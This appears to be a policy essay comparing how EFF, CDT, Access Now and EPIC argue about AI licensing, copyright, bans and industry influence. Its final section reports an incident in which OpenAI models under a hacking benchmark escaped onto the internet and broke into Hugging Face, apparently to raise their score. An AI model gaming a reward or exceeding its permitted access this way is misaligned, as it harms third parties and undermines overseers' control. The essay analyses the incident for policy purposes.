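EFF opposed a licensing commission in July 2023 and limits on release in June 2026, so its basic position did not change. Its conditional support for SB 1047 in March 2024 doesn't show a softer view of licensing, because it wanted the bill's public computing cluster.

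The two statements of June 2026 are harder to reconcile, but EFF is unlikely to have changed its mind in the two weeks between Guariglia's testimony and Noble and McSherry's post. Guariglia was giving a subcommittee general advice, while Noble and McSherry were attacking one set of export controls. Admitting that a better rule might be acceptable made their case more persuasive.

The concession also had a precedent in EFF's 2023 briefing, where EFF wrote that "targeted legislation is appropriate" where AI creates new harms. Even Guariglia wanted Congress to have enough information to pass "carefully targeted laws that address true AI risks." In its June 18 post, EFF criticized the Trump administration for cutting back rules on serious threats, such as AI-enabled attacks on government systems. EFF has therefore accepted targeted rules all along, but in these documents it never named one that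 it would accept for frontier models, which makes it easier for EFF to stay consistent.

EFF's contrast between the export controls and the voluntary review has become harder to maintain. If the Center for American Progress is right that the review became part of a de facto licensing system, EFF's objection to licensing now also applies to the review. It is unclear whether EFF has revised its view.

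### Paying for training data

EFF also makes the incumbency objection in copyright disputes. In a post from its series on AI and copyright, EFF argued that if developers needed permission to train on copyrighted works, only companies with large archives, or the money to buy access to them, could compete. Its example was Ross Intelligence, a startup that wanted to build an AI tool for legal research. Ross tried to license summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, which dominated the market with one other company. Westlaw refused and sued, and the lawsuit put Ross out of business.

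The objection is stronger against a duty to pay for training data than against a frontier license, because the cost does not depend on the size of the developer. EFF warned in 2023 that paying even a fraction of a penny per image would block AI development, since some models train on billions of images. At half a cent each, two billion images would cost $10 million, about seven times the computing cost of a training run of 10^24 operations at the prices assumed earlier. A developer doing a run of that size would be exempt from a frontier-model law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but not from a general duty to pay for training data.

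EFF doubted that the money would reach artists. It noted that the major record labels once received a combined 18 percent of Spotify and that musicians rarely benefited from such deals. It preferred antitrust enforcement, privacy laws and protections for workers. On its page about AI and competition, EFF also blames concentration on the amount of computing AI needs and on barriers that stop products from working together. If EFF were using small developers only as an excuse to oppose regulation, it would have little reason to ask for tougher antitrust enforcement against large ones.

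EFF raised the same objection to a disclosure rule, California's AB 412. In a letter of June 1, 2026, three days before Guariglia testified, EFF (2026) opposed the bill, which would make developers keep a list of the copyrighted works they had trained on. EFF called this impossible because the Copyright Office has no system for looking up works in bulk, and because someone may register a photograph after the developer has checked. The latest amendment exempted universities and governments, but the bill still covered volunteers and non-profits who adapt existing models. EFF thought the burden would entrench companies that could afford "to at least attempt to meet it."

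EFF began the letter by supporting "thoughtful transparency and accountability in AI," so it objected to this duty, not to disclosure in general. Its reasons do not apply to SB 53, because a company can describe its own safety procedures without looking up millions of photographs, and the law's revenue threshold spares small developers most of the work.

In the letter, EFF also told the California senators that federal copyright law might preempt AB 412. This is compatible with EFF's defense of state AI laws in 2025, because Congress long ago reserved most copyright questions for federal law, whereas the 2025 proposals offered no federal replacement. But the letter shows that EFF was defending particular state protections, not a general right of states to regulate AI.

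### Age checks and banned uses

EFF and CDT both filed briefs against a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. They feared that adults would no longer be able to read lawful material anonymously and that the identity records could leak. CDT raised much the same concern about cloud customers in 2024, and EFF did so about SB 1047.

CDT was more accommodating about identity checks for cloud customers, and it supported the government's aim there. The difference is reasonable because an age check applies to everyone who wants to read something, while many cloud customers are companies that already give their provider a name and a credit card. However, the two cases overlap when a cloud customer is a dissident running a website.

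The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025, applying intermediate scrutiny because the state was keeping children from material it may lawfully deny them. Officials defending identity checks on cloud customers could cite the decision to show that such checks are not automatically unconstitutional, but they would need a different justification because very few of those customers are children.

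Digital-rights groups have also asked for rules stricter than a license. In June 2021, Access Now and other organizations called for a ban on facial recognition and other remote biometric identification that allows mass surveillance in public places. Later that year, Access Now and more than 110 groups asked the EU to expand the AI Act's list of prohibited systems and create a way to update it, according to Access Now's *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights*.

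EFF also wants some prohibitions. In *Smart AI Policy Means Examining Its Real Harms and Benefits* (2026), it wrote that AI should never be part of a decision to arrest or deport someone, place a child in foster care, or deny important benefits. It added that putting a human in the process would not solve the problem, because a model trained on biased decisions learns to repeat them.

These bans fit the principle that governments should regulate uses. EFF restates this principle on its general AI page as a focus on "who uses AI, what products they use, and how they use them." Police who identify marchers by their faces are using a model on people, whereas a researcher who publishes a model hasn't yet used it on anyone.

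The groups are less consistent about evidence. A ban on facial recognition in public places applies to every police department, including one that has never misidentified anybody, and its supporters don't ask for proof that each new camera will do harm. Yet CDT wanted proof of marginal risk before officials restricted open models, and in 2023 EFF rejected the idea that regulation was needed to avoid catastrophe.

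Two things can justify some of this difference. Biometric surveillance had already led to wrongful arrests when the groups called for bans, while nobody had yet shown that a language model made a biological attack easier. A ban on police cameras also restrains the government, while requiring a license to publish gives it a new power over speech, so people who worry about state power can reasonably demand more evidence for licensing. But they can't reasonably keep relying on the evidence from 2023. After the attacks of summer 2026, the first justification is much weaker when applied to hacking than to biological weapons.

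### Why similar groups disagree

EPIC is a Washington group with a mission close to EFF's. In *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, a filing on AI deregulation, it wrote that the government has long regulated the safety of products, drugs and airlines, and that AI should not get "a special pass." EFF more often compares AI to encryption software.

Both groups work under the First Amendment, so different legal systems can't explain the contrast. EPIC gives more weight to people affected by a company's product, while EFF gives more to people who want to build or publish something. EPIC can make its comparison without supporting licensing. A drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine, but companies can sell most household products without it, and EPIC could want either arrangement for frontier models.

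CDT offers a better test of the legal explanation because it has offices in both the United States and Europe. In 2024 its Washington office criticized compute thresholds as a basis for restricting publication, and a year later CDT Europe relied on a threshold that triggers assessments. Part of the difference is legal, since European officials don't have to satisfy the First Amendment and the EU had already adopted its threshold, so CDT Europe was arguing about what should follow from it. But the rules also differed. An assessment leaves a company free to publish, so CDT might have accepted the same assessment in the United States.

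The idea that European law is built on rights is too simple an explanation for why European groups accept more regulation. *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (Mei and Sag, 2025) disputes that description of EU law, arguing that its AI rules grew out of a particular cultural, political and historical setting. Access Now also did not treat a European law as good in itself. Its Europe policy manager, Fanny Hidvégi, said the group's priority was "not to have an EU law on AI" but to have one that protected people's rights.

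### Do they echo the industry?

Some of the groups' arguments also appear in company lobbying. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter against limits on open weights. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* reports that the letter had more than 270 signatories by August 3. The companies presented openness as a way to promote competition and independence, much as CDT had in 2024.

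Truthout complains that open weights give people a corporate product but no control over the chips and data centers they need to use it on a large scale. It adds that agencies can use a downloaded model for surveillance as easily as a researcher can use it for science. Truthout was criticizing the companies and did not name any digital-rights group, but its point about infrastructure also limits CDT's competition argument. A $300 fine-tuning experiment shows that outsiders can adapt a model, but not that they can offer it to millions of people without renting computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

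A digital-rights group's agreement with AI companies is weak evidence of industry influence, because the companies disagree among themselves. Four days after the first letter, employees of frontier laboratories published another, signed by more than 1,300 people, asking the US government to support an international effort to slow development. A digital-rights group would have had allies in the industry whichever letter it preferred.

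Funding is more direct evidence. Guariglia told Congress that EFF gets less than 5 percent of its money from corporate sponsors and most of it from more than 30,000 members. Donations under $10,000 make up over 80 percent of the members' contributions. A $9,000 gift isn't small, and some members presumably work for technology companies, but no single company appears able to threaten EFF's budget. EFF also campaigns for antitrust enforcement and against company-assisted surveillance, work that industry sponsors would be unlikely to fund.

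The search did not cover CDT's or Access Now's accounts, so EFF's figures can't be used to rebut the same charge against them. The percentage matters more for CDT because it has long accepted donations from large technology companies. Its record on particular rules is only partly reassuring. In 2025, CDT Europe asked for more duties on the largest developers, which those companies had little reason to want, but its opposition to customer reporting in 2024 suited cloud providers as well as their customers.

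### What the attack on Hugging Face changed

The more serious charge is that digital-rights groups dismissed severe risks until one occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had weakened their usual refusals to help with hacking. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to improve their score. One expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* asked what more evidence of catastrophic risk anyone needed.

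Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the models "rogue." She thought their behavior came from a badly designed reward on a task OpenAI had given them, not from autonomy. She may be right, but the break-in at Hugging Face was real either way. Her explanation matters more for the remedy, because a laboratory can fix the test or isolate the machines without anyone deciding whether the model is fit for release.

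EFF argued in June that other developers were closing the gap with Anthropic's Mythos, and the attack a month later confirmed that part of its argument by showing what OpenAI's models could do. But officials could respond by putting controls on more models instead of lifting them from one. Guariglia's proposal to secure government computers would not have protected Hugging Face, a private company.

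Requiring a license to release a model would not have stopped the attack, since it happened during an internal test and one of the models was unreleased. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues more broadly that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Toh wrote the piece for the Brennan Center, a legal institute that works on civil liberties but is not mainly a technology group.

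This case is also difficult for anyone who wants to regulate only uses. No customer misused the models, so a rule for employers, landlords or police would not have applied. Lawmakers could count a dangerous test as a use and require precautions before it begins. Without such a rule, the law would apply only after the break-in, which would be too late for a harm that nobody can undo. Hoefer makes this argument against waiting for proof. It also weakens EFF's 2023 claim that there was "no inherent danger to open source AI," since nobody can recall published weights.

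EFF also argued in 2023 that existing laws already covered many of the harms. Hacking was illegal before July 2026, but the problem is finding out what happened. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Outside researchers had examined the incident only with OpenAI's consent. Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that about 10 percent of the logs were missing and that OpenAI did not let the investigators use the internal model largely responsible for the attack.

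Arnold and Llerena proposed a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence. The new body could open a case only after certain kinds of incident and would have to protect some confidential information. This design avoids most of digital-rights groups' objections to other rules. Developers would not need permission to publish, small companies would have no compliance costs unless they had a serious incident, and published criteria for opening a case would limit officials' discretion. The groups could still object to surveillance if investigators demanded customers' conversations, though an internal test should contain few of them. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, also wanted the government to examine systemic failures with regulation in mind.

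EFF's tone changed after the attack. In June it had told regulators to cut through the hype about Anthropic's models. On September 17, in *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) called lawmakers "rightly concerned" about the breaches and urged them to base AI cybersecurity rules on best practices. Noble had also co-written the June post, so different authors can't fully explain the change. In October, Quintin and McKinney (2026) warned ordinary computer users that *Computer Security Is About to Get a Lot Worse*.

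EFF still did not treat the breaches as a new kind of danger. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, published on November 16, McKinney and Python (2026) wrote that the breaches might feel new because AI was involved, but that longstanding security practices already existed. EFF's focus moved from the government's computers, which Guariglia had wanted to secure, to the companies running the models. This is the clearest change in emphasis by any of the groups, though the search did not cover what CDT and Access Now published about the attacks. EFF could support a law requiring laboratories to isolate their test machines and still object to licensing, because a company that followed the law could publish its model without asking anyone's permission.
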